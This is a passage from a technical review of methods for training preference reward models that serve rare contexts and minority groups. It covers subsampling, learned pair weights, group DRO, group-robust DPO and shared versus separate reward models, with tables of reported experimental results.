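| Equal sampling of groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling to equal groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Simple balancing gave most of the improvement. Group DRO's lead in the average comes almost entirely from MultiNLI, and on the other three datasets the differences between the balanced methods are no larger than the variation between runs. Subsampling was also the fastest, at 5 minutes per epoch compared with 39 for group DRO.

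Checkpoint selection mattered more than which of these methods was used. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the three group-based methods lost 10 to 17 points. Careful tuning probably also explains why plain training does so much better here than in the earlier comparison by Ghosal and Li, where a weaker baseline may have made the other methods look more effective.

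Discarding data can help because these datasets contain misleading shortcuts. A large classifier can recognise most waterbirds by the water behind them and memorise the few exceptions. Giving the exceptions extra weight does not prevent this if training runs long enough. Subsampling, which removes most of the typical birds, makes the background useless as a clue. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that making a model larger raised its worst-group error under weighting and lowered it under subsampling. On CelebA, a large subsampled model had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a small weighted one.

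A reward model could have a similar problem if longer responses were usually better in common contexts but not in a rare one. But if the rare context just has too few examples, the model can learn shared features from the common pairs, and discarding them would waste information. The success of subsampling on these benchmarks is therefore no reason to expect it to help with a rare language.

Later studies found that balancing is less reliable than the table suggests. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) balanced datasets by class, meaning the label to be predicted. Without extensive tuning, repeating examples from the smaller class or giving them more weight could leave worst-group accuracy no better than without balancing. Subsampling the larger class was risky if it contained a small group, because some of that group was removed too. Preference pairs have no classes in this sense,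 but training on the same few pairs too many times is still a risk.

The paper's remedy was to discard some of the common examples at random, then sample the rest so that common and rare examples were drawn equally often overall. This did best on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA it avoided much of the collapse, but subsampling alone did better. With 980 common and 20 rare pairs, one could keep 100 of the common pairs and draw each rare pair five times as often as each remaining common pair. If none were discarded, each rare pair would have to be drawn 49 times as often.

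Balancing the data only for the last layer takes even less compute. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) first trains a classifier on the whole training set, then reinitializes its final layer and retrains it on held-out data, keeping the rest of the network fixed. This drastically improved worst-group accuracy when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, but not when the two were equally balanced.

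In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) found that weights can also do the balancing at this stage, since the final layer often can't fit the held-out data perfectly, but that the best weights depend on the layer's size relative to the amount of data. A reward model's scoring layer could be retrained this way, as long as the language model beneath it already represents what matters in the rare context.

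### Learning the weights from a target set

All these methods give the same weight to every pair in a context. But some pairs from common contexts may be very useful for learning about the rare context, and some pairs from the rare context may be mislabelled. Driss and colleagues therefore learn a separate weight for each pair from its effect on a *target set*, a small collection of reliable pairs from the context the developer cares about.

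The weights all start at 1. The algorithm trains a reward model, measures its loss on the target set, and calculates how that loss would change if each training pair had slightly more weight. It lowers the weight of pairs that raise the target loss, raises the weight of pairs that reduce it, and repeats the process. For a single training step of size η, the effect of pair i's weight on the target loss L′ would be

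∂L′/∂wᵢ = −η (∇L′ · ∇ℓᵢ)

where ℓᵢ is the pair's loss. A pair therefore gains weight if its gradient points in the same direction as the target set's gradient, whichever context it comes from. Driss and colleagues calculate the effect over long stretches of training, because looking only one step ahead worked considerably worse.

Learned weights also beat selecting useful pairs and dropping the rest. On the STEM target, the best selection method reached a test loss of 0.619, compared with 0.578 for learned weights. In another experiment, repeated rounds of learning lowered the loss from 0.663 to 0.557, which means the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct answer rose from 52% to 57%.

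The method needs several complete training runs to learn good weights, but a developer can use a small model for these runs. Driss and colleagues also trained a simple formula that predicts a pair's weight from a numerical summary of its text. They fitted it on a pool with 45,000 human judgements and applied it to the full pool of about 155,000. The resulting weights improved reward models of every size they tried, even though most of the human judgements had not been used to fit the formula.

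The weights are optimized for the chosen target, so nothing in the objective prevents neglect of contexts outside it. A developer with several neglected contexts would have to include all of them in the target set and again choose their target shares.

### Obtaining new pairs

New pairs from a rare context can help more than any weighting scheme because they increase the effective sample size. Collecting more data in the old proportions is much less efficient, since only one new pair in 50 would come from a context with a 2% share. Idrissi and colleagues questioned the advice to "just collect more data", because removing data had often improved accuracy in the worst group.

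Human judgements are the most direct source but also the most expensive. Anugraha and colleagues used existing data and AI labels, starting with more than 3 million public examples in 125 languages, including human preferences and questions with known answers. GPT-4.1 wrote any missing marking criteria and translated them. A large open model, GPT-OSS-120B, then wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict on each example.

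They kept an example only if the verdict was correct under three combinations of English and the example's own language. They also removed examples that a smaller model solved every time, since training on them would add little. After further selection, 100,000 examples in 72 languages remained. These filters help keep the labels accurate, but they may remove the most examples from languages that GPT-OSS-120B handles badly, which are often the ones that most need data.

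The table gives accuracy on two tests that the earlier comparison of languages did not fully cover. MM-Eval spans 18 languages, and IndoPref contains Indonesian preferences. As in that comparison, the English-only models were trained on far fewer examples.

| Starting model | Test | Before reward training | After English only | After 72 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MM-Eval | 80.1% | 79.4% | 82.6% |
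| Qwen3-8B | MM-Eval | 82.0% | 80.0% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | MM-Eval | 84.3% | 84.0% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | IndoPref | 68.8% | 70.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | IndoPref | 72.3% | 71.6% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | IndoPref | 73.2% | 72.7% | 74.1% |

The multilingual data improved the score in every row, by 0.6 to 3.4 points over the starting model. Anugraha and colleagues also used their largest reward model to choose training pairs for a 30-billion-parameter language model, which raised that model's win rate against GPT-4.1-mini across 23 languages from 39.1% to 45.2%. Choosing the pairs with Nemotron-49B, a larger multilingual reward model, raised the win rate to 47.0% but helped less on tests of regional knowledge and mathematics.

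Writing material in the target language may be slightly better than translating it. Native speakers of 12 languages rated the factual accuracy of the reasoning in the training data on a scale from 1 to 3. English reasoning scored 2.97, reasoning written in the target language 2.87, and translations of English reasoning 2.78. The ratings for logic had the same order. These differences are small compared with the variation in the ratings, so translation is still a reasonable option when nothing else is available.

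AI labels can also make a large dataset less useful than its size suggests. Driss and colleagues combined 45,000 human judgements with 110,000 from Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model. The combination did no better than the human judgements alone with equal weights, but it did better than either source with learned weights. Synthetic pairs are cheap enough to produce for almost any context, but a developer needs some trustworthy human pairs to find out which synthetic ones help.

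The same study comes closest to directly comparing weights with new data. Driss and colleagues had about 33,000 general comparisons and up to 6,796 STEM pairs. They tried adding all the STEM pairs to the training data, using them all as the target set for learning weights, and using 250 as the target set while training on the rest. The split had the lowest test loss for every amount of STEM data they tried, including a quarter of the pairs (about 1,700). A context with a few thousand pairs can therefore benefit from both remedies. One with only 20 pairs has too few for a target set of that size, so its developers would do better to collect more pairs first.

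## Does training for the worst group help?

Importance weighting and tempered sampling both need target shares, which someone usually has to choose before knowing which context the model will handle worst. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead adjusts the weights during training, using each group's current loss. Its objective is

min over θ of max over q of [q₁L₁(θ) + … + qₖLₖ(θ)]

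where θ stands for the model's parameters, L_g(θ) is group g's mean loss, and q is any set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. For a fixed model, the sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. The inner maximum therefore equals the largest group loss, so this is the worst-group objective in another form. The method needs a group label for every training example but none when the model is in use. Related methods need no group labels, because they guard against every shift within a chosen distance of the training data.

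### How the weights change

The objective is slightly older, but most later work builds on the algorithm and experiments of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal probability, and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size and the loss is the model's loss on that example.
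3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the model with the example's gradient, multiplied by the group's weight.

An earlier algorithm put all the weight on whichever group was currently worst. Sagawa and colleagues found this unstable in some settings, so their algorithm shifts the weight gradually. It takes less than 5% more time than ordinary training.

The effect is easier to see when all the groups change at once, as in the version in *FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The table starts with equal weights and uses a step size of 1.

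| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Starting weight | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| e^loss | 1.22 | 1.35 | 2.46 |
| Weight after one update | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Weight after five updates, if the losses stay the same | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

The three values of e^loss add up to 5.03, so group C's new weight is 2.46 / 5.03, or 0.49. In real training, the extra weight should lower group C's loss, and another group may then become the worst. Developers use much smaller step sizes, so that the weights reflect losses accumulated over many steps instead of one noisy batch.

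If the loss is convex, as it is when only a reward model's final scoring layer is trained, some fixed set of importance weights would give the same solution as group DRO, so group DRO is a way of finding those weights. This equivalence can fail for deep networks. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points where the best compromise has a loss of 0.6 on each, but minimising a weighted average always gives a loss of 1.0 on one of them, whatever the weights.

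### Networks that fit every group

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, the image and text datasets described earlier. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, usual settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Plain, strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
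| Group DRO, strong L2 penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Plain, early stopping | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With the usual settings, both methods reached at least 99% training accuracy in every group. Once every group's loss is close to zero, group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce, and multiplying a weight by e^(η × loss) hardly changes it. Group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. It gained 17 points on Waterbirds, but the worst group there was still 20 points below the average.

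A much stronger L2 penalty (10,000 times the usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA) prevents the model from fitting all the training data. With plain training, the resulting errors occurred in the rare groups. Training accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group fell to 35.7% with plain training but stayed at 97.5% with group DRO. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage carried over to new images. Regularisation alone therefore hurt the worst group and helped only when combined with group DRO. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help, but early stopping did.

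Sagawa and colleagues then tuned the settings of each method. Compared with plain training, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Sampling every group at the same rate achieved most of the worst-group gain on the two image datasets (88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA), but on MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, worse than plain training.

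Later experiments by Idrissi and colleagues reproduced group DRO's accuracy, but plain training did much better than in the original experiments. Group DRO's gains over plain training were therefore smaller, at 1.6, 7.2 and 10.4 points on the three datasets. MultiNLI is the only dataset where group DRO clearly beat simple balancing in both studies.

Reward models are usually trained briefly, which is a form of early stopping, so group DRO may work on them without unusual settings. This is an extrapolation from results on classifiers whose training data contained a known misleading shortcut.

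Even a regularised model can generalise worse on a small group than on a large one. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer tunes. With C = 1, this adds 0.22 to the loss for a group of 20 pairs and 0.03 for a group of 980. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Setting C too large improved results on small groups but worsened them on large ones.

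### High loss is not the same as neglect

Without that adjustment, group DRO weights each group by its loss, regardless of its size. A rare context with a loss of 0.1 gets almost no weight if another group's loss stays at 0.5, even if a little more training could bring the rare context's loss down to 0.01. Training on the average loss would still give the rare context its 2% share of the weight.

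Random labels cause a worse problem. Suppose the annotators in one group chose the preferred response by flipping a coin. On unseen pairs from that group, no reward model can have an expected loss below ln 2 (about 0.69). If every other group's loss is below 0.69, the coin-flip group keeps gaining weight and never improves. A large model may memorise the coin flips in its training pairs, which lowers the training loss but teaches it nothing useful.

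The objective also stops distinguishing good models from useless ones. A reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69 in every group. No model can get a lower loss on the coin-flip group, so this useless model has the lowest possible worst-group loss.

Excess loss corrects this by subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss, L*_g:

min over θ of max over g of [L_g(θ) − L*_g]

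The next table compares the two rules over ten updates with a step size of 1, starting from equal weights and assuming the losses stay the same.

| | Common group | Rare, neglected group | Coin-flip group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current loss | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Lowest achievable loss | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Excess loss | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Final weight, using loss | 3% | 5% | 92% |
| Final weight, using excess loss | 7% | 88% | 4% |

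L*_g is hard to estimate for a rare group. The upper limit from a separate model trained on the group is unreliable, because with few examples that model will do badly. Its high loss makes L*_g look high and the excess look small, so the group's rarity may keep it from getting extra weight. Training the shared model further on the group's pairs usually gives a better estimate, because that model keeps what it learned from other contexts. Zhao and colleagues' extra training on minority pairs shows how much room for improvement such a test can reveal.

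Repeated judgements of the same pairs give another estimate of the lowest possible loss. If 90% of annotators prefer the same response in each pair, that loss is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33. This estimate accounts for disagreement between annotators but not for comparisons that are too hard for the model. Any estimate also needs enough held-out pairs. If the losses on single pairs have a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean over 50 pairs has a standard error of 0.07, which is larger than the common group's excess in the table.

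A recent experiment outside preference learning supports reweighting by excess. *STaR-DRO* (2026) fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.3-70B on a structured prediction task with nine groups of labels. Standard group DRO lowered validation loss compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and the paper's new method lowered it by a further 34.4% on average. But the new method also carries information over between steps and limits the weights, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to the use of excess.

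Using excess loss doesn't resolve hidden conflicts. In the earlier example of users split 90:10 between two answers, each group could reach a loss near zero on its own, so subtracting these minimums changes almost nothing. Worst-group training still gives both answers the same reward (a margin of 0), which leaves each group with a loss of 0.69. Compared with average training, accuracy falls for the majority and rises only to chance for the minority. The reward model can satisfy both groups only if its input indicates which group the user belongs to.

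### Group-robust DPO

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adds a description of the group to the prompt, then applies the worst-group objective to DPO. The paper abbreviates the resulting method, group-robust DPO, as GRPO, but it is unrelated to the reinforcement learning algorithm with the same abbreviation.

The derivation starts with the usual goal of reinforcement learning from preferences: maximise the expected reward, minus β times a penalty for straying from a reference policy π_ref. The policy that achieves this is

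π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The margin is therefore

m = β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)]

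Putting this margin into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss, −log σ(m). Group-robust DPO averages that loss within each group and minimises the largest average. The policy acts as its own reward model, so the worst-group objective applies to its implicit rewards.

Ramesh and colleagues also prove that applying the worst-group objective when optimising the policy gives the same loss as applying it when learning the reward. If the prompts identify the group, the best response for one group doesn't restrict the policy's response to another, so conflicts arise only because the groups share the model's parameters.

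The algorithm draws pairs in proportion to how often each group appears in the data, then corrects for group size. It multiplies a pair's loss by N/N_g when updating the group weights, and multiplies the pair's gradient by the same factor when updating the policy, where N is the total number of pairs and N_g is the number in that pair's group. A group with 2% of the data supplies about one draw in 50, but the loss and gradient of each of its pairs are multiplied by 50. On average, group size cancels out, and only the group's weight determines its influence.

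This correction makes the updates noisier. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, but their bound also contains the factor √(N/n), where N is the total number of examples and n is the number in the smallest group. Sampling the groups equally often would replace N/n with the number of groups. With two groups that have 98% and 2% of the data, N/n is 50 and the number of groups is 2, so sampling in proportion to group size needs 25 times as many steps for the same guarantee. Ramesh and colleagues still preferred proportional sampling because it was numerically more stable.

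### What happened in the experiments

Ramesh and colleagues first used 300 simulated preference pairs from two groups and repeated each experiment 20 times. When the groups differed only in size, with an 80:20 split, group-robust DPO did slightly better than weighting each group inversely to its size. When one group's comparisons were also harder, with the two options much closer in value, group-robust DPO had a larger advantage because weights based on size can't correct for a difference in difficulty.

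They ran the same tests with IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin instead of ever larger ones. In one setting where the groups differed only in size, the group-robust version of IPO exactly matched importance weighting. In another, where the groups differed in difficulty, it had a lower worst-group validation loss than plain IPO but made larger errors when choosing the best option, so a lower worst-group loss does not guarantee better decisions.

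The main test with real opinions used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each prompt named a country and asked a survey question. The preferred response was that country's most popular answer, and the rejected one was a random alternative. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, with IPO and with its group-robust version, and averaged the results over five runs. The robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy in the worst group, and its losses were more even across countries.

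The survey does not show that the method helps rare groups in particular. The datasets ranged from 309 questions for China to 712 for Japan. Groups 2 and 5 did worst and received more weight. If the groups are numbered in the order the countries are listed, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so the method was helping a difficult group rather than a rare one. Ramesh and colleagues say their method has no significant advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

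In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) found much smaller gains. They used preference data based on a dataset of texts about emotions and clustered it into six groups of similar texts. They compared plain DPO with a group-only version of their method, which includes group-robust DPO as a special case. They trained two small language models and tested each on data like the training data and under four kinds of shift, including changed group shares and reworded prompts.

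Across these ten comparisons, worst-group accuracy rose by about 0.3 points on average, with changes ranging from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 1.3. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B when the group shares changed.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 81.8% | 76.2% |
| Group weights only | 83.0% | 76.8% |
| Prompt changes only | 82.8% | 80.4% |
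| Full method | 84.6% | 81.7% |

"Prompt changes" means training on small, deliberately unhelpful changes to the model's numerical representation of each prompt. This helped the worst group more than reweighting did, even though the test changed the group shares. This may be because clusters of similar texts don't correspond to groups with different needs, so reweighting them corrects little. Jian and Yang also limit how far the weights can move from the training shares.

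Their theory shows that a worst-group objective doesn't replace missing data. For a simplified kind of policy, they bound the distance between the learned parameters and the ideal ones. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to the inverse fourth root of the number of pairs in the smallest group, so halving it takes 16 times as many pairs from that group, however many the other groups have.

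Rakhmasari and colleagues used group-robust DPO to train models to answer questions about European financial regulation. On 100 test questions, plain DPO and group-robust DPO offered a better trade-off than ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, which produced more citations but left most of them unsupported. This suggests group-robust DPO is practical, but overall scores can't show whether it helped the worst group.

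### Few tests on explicit reward models

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to directly compare group DRO with average training on an explicit reward model. The evidence for group-robust DPO comes from policies with implicit rewards, and the image results come from classifiers.

Zhao and colleagues made the closest comparison. Their baselines for personalised reward models included fixed reweighting and a fairness penalty, but not group DRO.

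| Accuracy (%) | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Fairness penalty | 71.3 | 90.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 |
| Reweighting | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |

Reweighting scored 3 points higher than P-RLHF for the minority on both datasets. For the majority, it scored slightly higher on Personal-LLM but 2 points lower on DSP. Group DRO might have found better weights, or it might have concentrated on users whose simulated preferences were hard to predict.

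*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) does modify the training of explicit reward models, but its objective differs from the worst-group objective. It requires the probability of ranking a pair correctly to be equal across demographic groups to within a tolerance, because exact equality is often impossible. A reward model can satisfy this constraint by doing worse on the best group, which never improves the worst-group objective. Equal accuracy might still be a better target if one group has a high loss that no model can reduce.

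Policies trained with reinforcement learning provide some indirect support. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that accuracy on the worst group of mathematics problems rose from 33.9% to 39.6%.

A direct test would be to train the same reward model on the same pairs, once each with average training, equal sampling, group DRO and excess loss, then measure each group's accuracy on new pairs. Varying a group's share of the pairs and its label noise separately would show whether each method responds to rarity or to loss.

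### Which group to sample next

The methods so far use a fixed training set. A developer who can still collect judgements must also decide which group to collect them from. The theory of learning from several distributions covers how many examples an algorithm needs to bring its worst-group loss within ε of the best possible.

Estimating one group's mean loss to within ε takes about 1/ε² examples. Any group could be the worst, so m groups require at least on the order of m/ε² examples. For 20 groups and ε = 0.05, that is 400 examples per group, or 8,000 in total, ignoring constant factors.

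The bound that Sagawa and colleagues proved for their algorithm implies that about m² log m / ε² examples are enough. Later algorithms reduced this to about m log m / ε², which is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum and, for 20 groups, is 20 times fewer examples, again ignoring constants. The later algorithms draw more examples from groups with high losses, instead of drawing from every group equally often and multiplying the gradients by the weights.

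Most of them assume either one example per round or one from every group. Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*, allow the number to vary between rounds, as it might if the number of available annotators changed from day to day. Each round of their algorithm works as follows:

1. It observes r, the number of groups it can sample in this round.
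2. It picks one group with probability equal to the group's current weight, so groups with high past losses are more likely.
3. If r is more than 1, it picks the other r − 1 groups at random from those that remain.
4. It draws one example from each chosen group, updates the model with the example from the first group, and uses all the losses to update the group weights.

The random choices prevent the algorithm from ignoring a group that looked easy early on. To update the weights, the algorithm divides each observation by the probability of having sampled that group. Suppose there are 20 groups, r is 5, and a group has a weight of 0.02. The probability of sampling it is 0.02 + 0.98 × 4/19, or about 23%, so an observation is multiplied by about 4.4. If r were 1, the probability would be only 2%, and an observation would be multiplied by almost 50. In that case, the algorithm adds a small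 constant to the probability, which limits the noise but introduces a slight bias.

After t rounds with r₁, r₂, …, r_t examples, the error is at most of order

(1/t) · √[(m/r₁ + m/r₂ + … + m/r_t) · log m]

If r stays the same, this simplifies to √(m log m / (rt)). Since rt is the total number of examples, the algorithm needs about m log m / ε² examples for any r from 1 to m. Larger rounds reduce the number of updates but not the amount of data needed.

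The experiments matched this prediction. Bai and colleagues trained a linear classifier for toxic comments on top of a frozen language model, using data with 16 groups. To bring the highest group loss down to 0.64, their algorithm needed 7 seconds and about 102,000 examples, while a method that used one example at a time needed 79 seconds and 120,000 examples. For an easier target of 0.68, their algorithm was again much faster but needed more examples, 69,000 compared with 61,000.

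The guarantees assume a convex loss between 0 and 1. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the parameters of a reward model's final layer, and a developer can rescale it to that range if the scores are bounded. The theory could therefore apply when a developer trains only that layer, but not when training the whole network. It also assumes a supply of new examples from every group, which drawing the same 200 pairs repeatedly doesn't provide.

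The theory is therefore most relevant to deciding which pairs people should judge next. Here too, a rule based on loss could direct much of the annotation budget to a group whose annotators answer at random. Bai and colleagues suggest extending their method to minimax regret optimisation, which uses excess loss. This would require estimating each group's lowest achievable loss before deciding where new judgements would be most useful.

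## Should a rare context have its own reward model or share one?

Reweighting and group DRO change how much each context counts in training, but all contexts still share one set of parameters. A developer could instead give a rare context its own reward model. Data from other contexts then can't distort its scores, but the model has to learn everything from the rare context's few pairs, including what all contexts have in common. If 200 of 10,000 pairs come from the rare context, a shared model gets 98% of its training data from other contexts, while a separate model has only 200 pairs to learn from. Most recent methods fall between these two options.

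### Why one reward can't fit two groups

One argument for separate models comes from *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which proves that a single reward model must misrepresent a group whose preferences differ from everyone else's, and that the error grows as the group's share shrinks.

Suppose the majority prefers answer A to answer B 90% of the time, the minority prefers A 20% of the time, and the minority supplies 10% of the judgements. Average training fits the blended rate, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. That is 0.07 from the majority's rate and 0.63 from the minority's. In general, if two groups' preference rates differ by ε, a group that supplies a share η of the judgements is ε(1 − η) from the blend.

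The next step turns this into a statement about the reward model. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the feature vector's length never exceeds D, a small change in the weights can change the predicted probabilities only slightly. A large error in the probabilities therefore implies a large error in the weights, of at least

ε(1 − η) / (4D)

A policy trained on the blended reward then does worse than the group's best policy, and the lower bound on this gap also grows with ε and 1 − η.

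The proof assumes a linear reward, unlimited data and a model whose input doesn't include which group is judging. The bound for the policy also contains the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, which is close to zero if some combination of features hardly varies in the data. That is likely with thousands of features, so the theorem is little help in estimating how large the harm is in practice.

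An error in the weights doesn't always produce a wrong ranking. If the minority preferred A 60% of the time, the blended preference for A would be 87%, and the single model would still rank the pair correctly for both groups. The theorem also doesn't rule out a shared model whose input identifies the user.

### One reward model per group

Chakraborty and colleagues' own method, MaxMin-RLHF, learns several reward models and then trains one policy:

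1. Start with one reward model for each expected group.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that makes that person's judgements most probable.
3. Retrain each reward model on its own annotators' judgements, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
4. Train the policy in rounds. In each round, find the group with the lowest average reward and update the policy to raise that group's reward, minus the usual penalty for straying from the original model.

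The method requires data on who made each judgement and the number of groups to look for, but not which group each annotator belongs to. In tests with 60 simulated annotators, split evenly between two groups, it sorted all of them correctly after four iterations.

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. With a single reward model, the policy wrote the positive reviews that 80% of the simulated annotators wanted, but not the short ones that the other 20% wanted. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. A short positive review could satisfy both groups, so this compromise was fairly easy.

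A larger experiment used Tulu 2 7B, and GPT-4 simulated annotators with two different tastes. The win rate below is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 judged the trained policy's response better than the original model's.

| Training | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
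| One reward model, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward model, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The single model's accuracy for the minority fell to about chance while the minority was still a third of the users. So when preferences conflict, a group doesn't have to be very rare for a single model to predict its preferences poorly.

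The evidence for MaxMin-RLHF itself is weaker than the table suggests. Its reward models appear to have been trained on equal numbers of majority and minority users, so the fair comparison is with the 1:1 row. In that comparison the minority's win rate is 8 points higher, and on two other datasets it is 2 and 3 points higher. Each policy answered only 50 prompts, so the sampling error is about 14 points either way.

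The experiment also doesn't show what happens when one group's reward model has little data. In Mukherjee and colleagues' replication of the film-review experiment, MaxMin-RLHF's results approached parity only when the minority share reached about 20%.

Another weakness of Step 4 is that the overall level of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. If one group's model gave every response 5 more points, that group would look well served, and the policy's training would concentrate on the other group. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the published version of their paper and rely on restricting rewards to a certain class of linear functions to make the groups' scores comparable.

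### Shared features with a small head for each group

Mukherjee and colleagues' alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, keeps the policy objective but changes how the reward models learn. A fixed language model turns each prompt and response into d features. MaxMin-RLHF learns d separate weights for each group. SharedRep-RLHF writes group u's weights as

θ_u = B·w_u

where B is a matrix with d rows and K columns that all groups share, and w_u is a short list of K numbers for the group. Each column of B is a direction of preference, such as brevity or correctness, and w_u sets how much the group cares about each one.

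Suppose there are 1,000 features and 20 groups, and the shared matrix B has five columns. Without B, a rare group's 200 pairs would have to determine 1,000 weights. With B, they have to determine only five numbers, and all 10,000 pairs across the groups help to determine B itself.

Mukherjee and colleagues prove a bound on each group's error that shrinks with the square root of the whole dataset's size, rather than the size of the group's own part. The bound can't hold literally for the smallest groups, since a group with no pairs would get the same guarantee even though nothing in the data determines its w_u. A more realistic estimate has one error term for B that depends on the whole dataset and another for w_u that depends on the group's own pairs, much like the formula Rolf and colleagues fitted to their classifiers.

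They tested the method with two groups in each task. For film reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority's score was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. For school mathematics, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%, but the majority otherwise wanted brevity and the minority wanted detailed Socratic explanations. The table shows the minority's average score and the win rate against a policy trained on the true rewards. That policy's average minority score was 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for mathematics.

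| Minority share | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Maths, separate | Maths, shared | Maths win rate, separate | Maths win rate, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 31.7% | 22.8% |

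In the review task, sharing a reward model helped the minority at every minority proportion, and it helped the majority too. When the minority made up 1% of the data, sharing raised the majority's score from 0.45 to 0.69. The majority probably benefited because the policy objective prioritizes whichever group looks worst off, so a badly estimated minority reward can mislead the policy in a way that harms both groups.

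In mathematics, the shared model did better when the minority's share was 10% or less, but separate models did better at 15% and 20%. The shared model's largest advantage, 20 points of win rate at 5%, partly reflects an oddly poor result for separate models, which did much better at 1%. The shared model's minority score also tended to fall as the minority's share rose. Both patterns suggest that results vary considerably between training runs.

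In a third task, single-turn dialogue, the majority wanted responses that were helpful and, above all, harmless, while the minority cared only about helpfulness. At a 1% minority share, the shared model raised the minority's average score from −0.04 to 0.02 but lowered the majority's from −0.12 to −0.33. The majority already had the lower score, so the result was worse by the method's own worst-group standard.

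It is not obvious why sharing helps when there are only two groups. If B has two columns, one can hold the majority's weights and the other the minority's, which amounts to two separate reward models. Mukherjee and colleagues used two columns for reviews and 16 for mathematics, so the shared model could learn almost anything that separate models could. The gains presumably arise during training, when the majority's pairs shape the shared layer before the minority's head has learned much.

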